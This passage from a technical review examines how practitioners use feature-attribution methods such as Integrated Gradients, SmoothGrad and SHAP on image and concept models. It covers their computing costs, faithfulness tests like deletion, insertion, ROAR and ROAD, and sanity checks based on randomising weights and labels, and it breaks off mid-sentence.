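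Attribution, which the paper calls feature importance, was by far the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values, which divide credit in the same way as the Shapley-Shubik method. The paper mentions only one organisation that used Integrated Gradients. This organisation, which worked with financial institutions, applied the method to language models to show content moderators which word contributed most to a review being flagged as malicious. It used Shapley values for credit decisions. Ankur Taly, who helped invent Integrated Gradients, is one of the study's authors, so the interviewers are unlikely to have overlooked that method. Another organisation used plain gradients to choose which words to alter when testing a sentiment model. The paper describes nobody using SmoothGrad.

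The citation therefore supports a claim about attribution in general. Popular methods can produce unfaithful maps, but Margeloiu and colleagues' choice was still reasonable, because an engineer who wants to inspect a CBM will probably try whatever a standard library offers.

Most people who read the explanations were machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models and check them before release. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by a decision, partly because the explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed. Sometimes they disagreed because the model had learned a spurious correlation.

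One case closely resembles the problem of concept maps. A company that detected facial expressions in videos of drivers used gradient-based heatmaps to check which parts of the image its models used. Its smile detector relied on the mouth, as the engineers expected. But its detector for raised cheeks, trained on the same videos with different labels, also relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a good enough clue. To limit such problems, the company trained a separate model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and then fitted a simple model to their outputs. This design is very close to a concept bottleneck. It shows which signs led to the prediction, but each detector could still rely on the wrong part of the face.

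The engineers' explanation of the cheek detector is plausible, but the paper describes no separate test of whether the heatmap was right. The engineers could inspect the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames, and averaging them did not help because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. Someone checking "striped wing" on thousands of bird photographs would have the same problem.

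### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Attribution is still common, but its users are spread across many methods. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project. Of these, 24 had used attribution, and their answers covered 16 techniques, so no single technique can account for more than nine of the 24 mentions. About 71% of the respondents worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results mainly describe researchers.

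When asked why they had picked a method, 53% of respondents mentioned easy implementation or good documentation, 47% mentioned popularity, and 29% mentioned rigorous research and testing. Margeloiu and colleagues' reasoning was evidently quite typical. Popularity can sustain itself, since researchers who choose a method because others use it give later researchers another example to cite.

Respondents most often wanted to understand patterns in data or to increase trust (59% each), followed by debugging (53%). Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations. Other machine learning specialists were the most common audience, at 62%, but half of the respondents also had domain experts in mind.

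*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who worked on language. Eight had used SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Seven had used LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Neither these interviews nor the survey above shows how many people apply Integrated Gradients to images. A review of industry practice, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), reports that practitioners now customise SHAP and LIME to highlight the features that matter most to their audience.

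SHAP and LIME need only a model's outputs, so they work on decision trees and other models that have no useful gradients. This gives them an advantage outside image recognition, because such models are common for tables of financial or medical records. Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations still relied on these older kinds of model. A bank's preference for SHAP is therefore weak evidence of what a team with an image network would choose.

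The categories also overlap. Captum's GradientShap method, for example, picks a random baseline, adds noise to the input, takes the gradient at a random point between the two, and multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline. Averaging this over many draws gives essentially expected gradients with SmoothGrad noise. Someone who reports using "SHAP" on an image network may therefore be using a relative of Integrated Gradients.

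### Libraries and cloud products

On images, the main alternative is Grad-CAM. It takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, and adds them up. The heatmap is smooth but coarse. In Inception v3, the last feature maps have only 8 by 8 cells for a 299 by 299 pixel image, so each cell is about 37 pixels wide and a bird's eye may fill only a small part of one.

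Public statistics don't show clearly which of these methods is used most. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 24,341 GitHub stars for the SHAP library, 11,641 for the best-known PyTorch package for Grad-CAM, and 5,388 for Captum. The Grad-CAM package has about twice as many stars as Captum but fewer downloads. DepScope lists 108,350 downloads a week on its *captum* page, about 6.6 times the 16,509 on its *grad-cam* page.

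Neither number is a count of users. Giving a star takes one click, and automated test systems may download the same package many times a day. Captum also implements Grad-CAM and several Shapley methods, so a download does not mean that anyone computed Integrated Gradients.

Captum makes Integrated Gradients easy to find by using it in the getting-started example on its home page. The developers still maintain the library. Version 0.9.0 came out in April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum* page, about a year after the previous release. The developers describe their main audience as people who build models and researchers who study explanations, which fits what Bhatt and colleagues found.

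Google sells access to Integrated Gradients through its cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists three attribution methods: sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients with image segmentation. Google recommends Integrated Gradients for low-contrast images such as x-rays and XRAI for natural photographs. By this advice, a user would choose Integrated Gradients for knee x-rays and XRAI for photographs of birds.

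XRAI computes Integrated Gradients with both a black and a white baseline, which helps with the black leg that a black baseline hides. It then divides the photograph into segments and ranks them by how much attribution they contain for their size. The segmentation uses only the photograph, so if XRAI highlights a neat wing shape for "striped wing", the outline comes from the segmentation and does not mean that the model recognised the wing as a unit.

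These products show that Google considers the methods worth offering, but not how many customers use them. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions alone are not enough to judge whether a model is fair or of sound quality. The introduction adds that attributions don't always show whether a problem comes from the model or from its training data.

### What a map costs

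The three gradient methods work on a trained model and need no labels for where a concept appears, so a hospital that already has a CBM can make concept maps for it the same day. The hospital needs access to the network itself to compute gradients. If a supplier provides only predictions over the internet, the hospital has to use a method such as LIME or ask the supplier for maps.

The methods differ greatly in computing time. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several of them at typical settings, which give the following costs for the bird model's 112 concepts:

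| Method | Setting | One concept | All 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | None | 1 backward pass | 112 backward passes |
| SmoothGrad | 20 noisy copies | 20 backward passes | 2,240 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps | 50 backward passes | 5,600 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad noise | 50 copies, 50 steps each | 2,500 backward passes | 280,000 backward passes |
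| LIME | 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 forward passes | 5,000 forward passes |

Grad-CAM costs even less than a plain gradient map, since its backward pass stops at a late layer.

A backward pass takes roughly one to two times as long as a forward pass, so Integrated Gradients is far faster than LIME for one concept or one species. The usual argument that gradient methods are fast applies to a few outputs at a time. A single forward pass returns all 112 concept scores, so LIME can use the same 5,000 altered copies for every concept, while gradient methods need a new backward pass for each. For a complete set of concept maps, LIME therefore takes about as long as Integrated Gradients or less.

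Shapley values are harder to place in the table. Calculating them exactly is infeasible for a photograph. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, tests a sample of feature combinations, and in the paper's setup it used 100 background examples. It normally runs the model once per background example for each combination, so 1,000 combinations would take 100,000 forward passes. For images, users usually group pixels into regions first, which reduces the number of features but limits how precisely a map can locate a small concept.

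DeepLIFT is another alternative that takes little compute. Captum's developers found that it gave the same attributions as Integrated Gradients in a small demonstration network, and they note that it runs faster. However, their implementation does not support every activation function.

Of the users Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 29% had trouble with the computing resources or data their method needed, and 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

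### Do the explanations help people?

In the same survey, 44% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Nearly a quarter of respondents had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

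The most common check, used by 44%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This is a poor test of faithfulness, because an expert may reject a map that accurately shows a model relying on the wrong pixels. Similarly, Bhatt and colleagues found in 2019 that organisations generally treated experts' judgments as the implicit ground truth.

A better way to measure usefulness is to give people a task and test whether explanations help them do it better. Such experiments are uncommon in machine learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences, and only about 11% reported a user study of any kind. Some user studies, such as the one on maps from adversarially trained networks, collect opinions instead of testing whether people can use the maps to find a model's mistakes.

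Galinkin describes an experiment in which Arora and colleagues asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a language model became less confident in its prediction, without changing how a human reader would understand the review. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help participants lower the model's confidence. Participants did significantly better at changing the predicted label when they saw the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model. These weights may have been easier to apply to new text because they describe how the model treats a word in general, while an attribution describes one review. The result may not carry over to pixels, which people can't replace as readily as words.

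Galinkin also cites studies in which people trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, even a wrong or random one. He concludes that adopting current methods may be worse than not using them. The evidence does not support so strong a claim for engineers, who can test a suspicious map further, as the makers of the driver-monitoring system could. The claim is more persuasive for a doctor who sees a heatmap beside a diagnosis and cannot check it.

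Even a correct map may add little to what an expert already knows. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, without indicating which of its features matter or what to do next. Concept maps could partly help, because they attach a name to the highlighted area. With a map for "bone spur" that highlights the edge of the shin bone, a radiologist can see both what the model supposedly found and where. But the name can mislead her if concept leakage affects the score.

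## Scoring a map by changing the pixels it marks

An expert can judge whether a map looks plausible, but a test of faithfulness has to involve the model. The usual approach is to alter some pixels and run the model again. If a map for "striped wing" is faithful, altering its highest-scoring pixels should change the concept's score more than altering other pixels would. The test needs no annotation of the wing, and a map that highlights the breast can do well if the model uses the breast to predict the concept. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road. Comparing its map with a box drawn around the car would count the road as a mistake, even though the network uses it.

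### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such scores. For *deletion*, the user replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with the highest attributions, and plots the predicted probability against the share of pixels replaced. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. *Insertion* starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

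Pixels restored to a plain canvas can form misleading shapes, so that an oval patch might make the network predict a balloon. Insertion therefore starts from a blurred canvas, which has fewer sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. With concepts, the colour of the filling also matters. If the concept is "grey wing", replacing the wing's pixels with grey may leave the score unchanged or even raise it, so a correct map would get a bad deletion score.

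The two scores can also contradict each other. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these averages on ImageNet, where RISE is Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, which builds a map from the model's scores for randomly masked copies of the image:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |
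| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order on insertion from their order on deletion, although scores varied widely between images and the methods' deletion scores differ only slightly.

Redundant evidence is one possible reason insertion and deletion favor different maps. Suppose a model's score for "striped wing" is 0.6 if at least one of two wing stripes is visible, plus 0.4 if the beak is visible. One map ranks a stripe first and another ranks the beak first, and the model uses both features. Inserting the stripe alone raises the score to 0.6, while inserting the beak alone raises it to only 0.4, so the stripe map starts better on insertion. The beak map starts better on deletion, because removing the beak lowers the score by 0.4 and removing one stripe doesn't change it.

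### Predicting the size of the change

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a property that also depends on the attributions' values. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set $A$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i(x) = S(x) - S\big(x_{A \to 0}\big),$$

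where $R_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $x_{A \to 0}$ is the input with the features in $A$ set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. When $n = 1$, each attribution has to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is how the occlusion method computes its scores in the first place.

The saturated model $S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ shows why one map can't satisfy the property for every $n$:

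| Pixels removed | Change in output | Sum from Integrated Gradients | Sum from occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row requires both attributions to be 0, and the second requires them to add up to 1. A single number per pixel cannot show that the pixels can substitute for each other.

Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ on a linear model, where they all give the same attributions. They also state that only linear models allow this, which is slightly too strong. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. The model $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has no such pair, and Integrated Gradients satisfies the property for every $n$ on it. The output only has to be a sum of functions of single features.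 Image networks are far from having this form, so the conclusion holds for them in practice.

Since no method could pass outright, they measured how close each came. For each input and each $n$, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output. They averaged this over about a thousand inputs per dataset, with $n$ running from 1 to about 80% of the features. The inputs were:

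- handwritten digits (MNIST), with a fully connected and a convolutional network, each trained with four activation functions;
- small photographs (CIFAR-10), with a simple convolutional network;
- 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with Inception v3;
- film reviews (IMDB), with a fully connected network and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network.

They scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so a removed pixel turned mid-grey. They tested Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occluding one feature at a time. They left out plain gradient maps because, they argued, taking absolute values hides evidence against a class. They also did not test SmoothGrad.

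Occlusion was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or relevance propagation. The first two gave very similar results except on the LSTM, which multiplies features together. On one of the digit networks, Input×Gradient came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods. All the methods were equivalent on the fully connected review network because that model was nearly linear. On Inception v3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a feature's effect.

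One handwritten zero illustrates the difference between small and large sets of pixels. Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty centre of the digit, and occlusion did not. Changing any single background pixel matters little to the prediction of a zero, but filling in the centre matters much more. Removing pixels in occlusion's order therefore changed the score faster at first, while the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect after about 20 pixels.

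Margeloiu and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients for their concept models partly because it had done well on several criteria. Ancona and colleagues' results only partly support this. Their study uses essentially one criterion, on which Integrated Gradients did well for large sets of features in small networks, about as well as the faster DeepLIFT. It did worse than occlusion on small sets of features, and a bone spur or a bird's eye covers only a small set of pixels. The gradient-based methods did worst on Inception v3, the network in the study most like the concept predictor of a bird model.

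*Infidelity*, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with a squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - [\,S(x) - S(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the map and $I$ is a random change to the image, drawn from a distribution the user picks. A lower score is better. Because the formula multiplies the map by the size of the change, the user can plug in gradients directly. Integrated Gradients attributions already include the distance from the baseline, so the user has to divide them by that distance first.

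The choice of $I$ largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to single pixels make the plain gradient optimal, while setting single pixels to zero makes occlusion optimal. Switching off random sets of pixels with particular weights makes Shapley values optimal. If the only change is from the photograph to the baseline, every method that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score. In the two-pixel example, suppose the user removes the left pixel, the right pixel or both, with equal probability. Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 1/6, but a map that gives each pixel ⅓ has an infidelity of only 1/9. If the user always removes both pixels, Integrated Gradients scores a perfect 0.

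Yeh and colleagues also found that averaging a map over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, usually lowers its infidelity and makes it more stable. This finding supports SmoothGrad better than its inventors' visual comparisons do, though it depends on the same choice of $I$.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

All these measures run a trained network on altered images unlike those it was trained on. The score may drop because of this difference, even if the altered pixels carried no useful evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced Integrated Gradients. They considered it less of a worry for linear models, where removing a feature can't cause strange interactions.

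Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on images like these.

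The proposed remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. The better the ranking, the further the new network's accuracy should fall. In a toy dataset with 4 informative features out of 16, removing features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last, quickly hurt a model that was not retrained, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

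Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet, to photographs of food (Food-101) and to Birdsnap, another collection of bird photographs. For each method and each share of removed pixels, they trained five networks. As controls they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the model. On Birdsnap, where a network trained on unaltered photographs reaches 66.65%, accuracy after retraining was:

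| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 59.7% | 56.3% | 44.3% |
| Gradients | 62.1% | 58.3% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64.8% | 64.1% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.9% | 33.0% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 41.7% | 33.2% | 9.2% |

Lower numbers are better, so all three standard methods did worse than chance. When the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest were removed, the remaining 10% were enough for almost full accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared (here the average of the squares) and VarGrad did far better than either control, and the pattern was similar on the other two datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, despite satisfying its axioms.

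The sign of the attributions explains part of this result. The standard rankings run from the most positive value to the most negative, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative comes last and remains after 90% of the pixels are removed, even though it has a large effect on the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values of a single map before ranking, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, gradients and Integrated Gradients did slightly better than random. The worse-than-random result therefore applies to signed rankings, whereas most published gradient heatmaps show absolute values. Squaring alone fell far short of SmoothGrad-Squared, so averaging the squares seems to help too. The paper's accuracy table omits SmoothGrad maps ranked by absolute value, which is how Smilkov and colleagues display them.

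Retraining also means that the test scores a different network from the one the map explains. This is a serious problem for concepts with class-level labels. Suppose the original model does use the wing to predict "striped wing", and a correct map leads the researcher to remove the wing from every photograph. The new network can learn to predict the same label from the beak. Its accuracy then barely falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. Retraining also takes many runs. With five shares of removed pixels and five networks for each share, testing one method takes 25 training runs per concept, or 2,800 for all 112 bird concepts.

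### When the hole gives away the answer

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed how this affects the scores in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their simplest example, the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. With a good map, the researcher blanks out the object, and the retrained network can then classify the image correctly from which side is blank.

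Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ for the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, namely the class information in the remaining pixels. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third would cancel the second if nobody could tell which pixels were missing, but it vanishes when the filling is one fixed colour, because the hole is then plain to see.

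To test how much the positions of removed pixels reveal about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad noise, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Masks probably reveal less about bird species, which have more similar outlines than CIFAR-10's ships and horses. In Hooker and colleagues' images, removing the pixels marked by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, but accuracy on Birdsnap still fell to around 10%.

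Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the hole hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing as well, the program solves the equations for all of them together, and it then adds a little noise. The new filling changed the ranking of four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 (in the table, the last three names stand for Integrated Gradients combined with that method):

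| Filling and order of removal, with retraining | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Mean colour, highest-ranked pixels first | Plain, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
| Mean colour, lowest-ranked pixels first | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Neighbour mean, either order | SmoothGrad, plain, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

SmoothGrad goes from worst to best in the usual removal order when only the way removed pixels are filled in changes. Across all eight methods in the study, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also came to agree, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD skips the retraining and scores one method in 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

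These results weaken the ROAR finding against SmoothGrad but don't quite reverse it. Even with the mean-colour filling, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did not beat plain Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, although they had on the larger photographs, so the dataset matters as well as the filling. A correlation of 0.61 also leaves considerable disagreement. ROAD has a weakness with concepts too. If a map marks the inside of a plain grey wing but not its edge, ROAD fills the hole with grey from the neighbouring pixels, and the score for "grey wing" hardly changes.

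### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the older tests, often several at once. Kim and colleagues report ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion scores for their variant of Integrated Gradients. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fillings, which avoids picking one but doesn't explain why the scores differ between them.

*Back to the Baseline* (December 2025) describes a trade-off in which the fillings that remove information most effectively also push images out of the training distribution fastest. Deletion scores therefore depend heavily on the filling. Insertion scores depend on it less because insertion begins with an image already unlike the training images, so the best scores go to maps that make it look normal again in the fewest steps. This may favour pixels that restore the general look of a photograph over those that carry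 the evidence for one class.

The size of the gap between two methods can also depend on the test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a new method with several older ones. On deletion with a grey filling, the new method differed on average by 26.5 from SmoothGrad and 26.9 from Integrated Gradients, so the two older methods look almost equal. On a version of ROAD that alters 20% of the pixels, it differed by 41.3 from SmoothGrad and 4.1 from Integrated Gradients.

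*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It applies 13 methods to eight networks, seven of them vision transformers or related designs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness correlation, one of its two faithfulness measures, is close to Ancona and colleagues' test with a single value of $n$. Random sets of 224 features are replaced, and their summed attributions are correlated with the changes in output. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no consistent difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$).

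This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 random sets per image. When the true correlation is zero, a correlation from 20 samples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, and the typical spread in their results was 0.234, so the score for one image is almost pure chance. They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which removes completeness, the property that should have helped Integrated Gradients most. They limit their conclusion to this configuration.

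Their other measure, the faithfulness estimate, also compares attributions with changes in output, but alters 448 features at each step. Its results for the three methods were:

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (original vision transformer) | PVT-v2 (later transformer) | MaxViT-S (later transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.228 | 0.307 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | −0.269 | −0.328 |
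| Integrated Gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.213 | −0.056 |

Gradients ranked first on ResNet-50 and last on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad scored respectably on ResNet-50 but strongly negative on the two later transformers. For the eleven methods that run on every network, the published scores have a rank correlation of 0.49 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but only 0.15 between ResNet-50 and MaxViT-S. The differences between methods on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction ($p = 0.055$), and Nishankar and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

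They also measured how well rankings of methods carried over between networks in a location test, which checks whether a map's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the classic results, including all of ROAR's, come from convolutional networks. The older rankings are a poor guide to choosing a method for CBMs built on CLIP, which often uses a vision transformer.

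Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (November 2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. They compare infidelity with two one-step measures related to insertion and deletion. *Sufficiency* is the drop in score when only the top-ranked features remain, and *comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are removed. They show that any two of the three measures can give the better score to different explanations of the same prediction. In their view, "faithful" leaves open what a map is meant to show about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that, and how to combine the results. They say those choices have to be based on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the reasons that American lenders must give for refusing credit.

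For a concept map, deletion suits a user who wants to know which pixels the score for "striped wing" depends on, and insertion suits one who wants to know which pixels would be enough to produce it. The two sets of pixels can differ even if the user understands the model perfectly, especially if the model learned from class-level labels.

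## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

Testing a map by removing pixels produces unnatural images, and the result depends on what replaces the pixels. Researchers can avoid both problems by changing the model or its training data, so that they know in advance something that must be true of a faithful map. For example, erasing everything a network has learned should change its maps, and making a watermark the only clue to the label should lead the maps to highlight the watermark.

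### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced two tests that destroy what a network has learned. In the parameter test, the researcher computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random values, and computes the map again for the same photograph and output. The researcher then does the same to each layer below in turn until no trained weights remain, which takes 17 steps in Inception v3. In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

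Both tests use four measures of how similar two maps are. Two are rank correlations, one of the signed attributions and one of their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges. Two maps of pure noise score close to zero on all four.

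Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed greatly in both tests. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that SmoothGrad's map for a fully random network resembles the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, as it did for plain gradients, but the maps stayed similar to the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG. A viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks were randomized. In the label test, the signs of the attributions changed but the shape of the handwritten digit remained.

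The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed. On a hand x-ray, the maps for a trained bone-age model and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

An untrained network can produce outlines because of its architecture. The paper analyses a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the derivative is constant, but at the edge of a wing the set of active ReLUs changes and so does the derivative.

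### Why an Integrated Gradients map keeps the outline

Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and this distance does not depend on the model. Suppose that an image has four pixels and the baseline is black. One network has average gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −1, and another has −2, 4, −1 and 3:

| Pixel value | Attribution, first network | Attribution, second network |
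|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |

The gradients are unrelated, but the absolute attributions rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation of the signed attributions is −1 here and would average zero over many random gradients.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, made this argument in its defense in *A Note about*. They were replying to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), where an earlier version of the parameter test used only absolute values. About 80% of the pixels in a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution from every network, and the ties push the absolute correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the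 black pixels, this correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by two random vectors gives nearly the same figure, 0.424. When they restored the signs, the correlation dropped to zero even with the black pixels included.

They also observed that the attributions of a randomised network sum to almost zero, because its score for the original label collapses. Rescaling each heatmap to full brightness hides this. Their reply answers the criticism for signed attributions, but not for the absolute-value heatmaps that many people look at.

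Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation was almost half as large without the multiplication. They recommend comparing maps with and without it. If the stripes in a map for "striped wing" disappear without the multiplication, they came from the photograph.

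### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Maps from a trained network and a random one can also look alike because both are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit, which is also the correct region to highlight for the trained network.

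They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, if any. Both reached 99% accuracy. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name and differed visibly from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the original one.

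Yona and Greenfeld did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but their objection applies to bird photographs. These usually show one bird near the centre, so a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that cover it. Comparing maps for two concepts on the same photograph would be a stricter test, but only if the model uses different pixels for each concept, and the user doesn't know whether it does.

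Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the parameter test gives noisy maps better scores. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if the maps are unrelated noise, so random attributions get an almost perfect score. The noise in gradient maps improves their scores for the same reason. In a separate test that replaced patches of the image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the parameter test.

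Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the network from the top preserves much of its behaviour. The lower layers still determine which parts of the image produce strong activations, and random weights above them seldom reverse this. Suppose that two groups of channels are equally large, that activations in the first are at least five times as large as in the second, and that the random weights give the first group a positive total. By their formula, the second group's total then exceeds the first's at most 6% of the time. A faithful map should therefore still partly resemble the original. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank methods that do respond.

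Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the reward for noise. The scores of gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad, got considerably worse, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The other version randomises the whole network at once and computes

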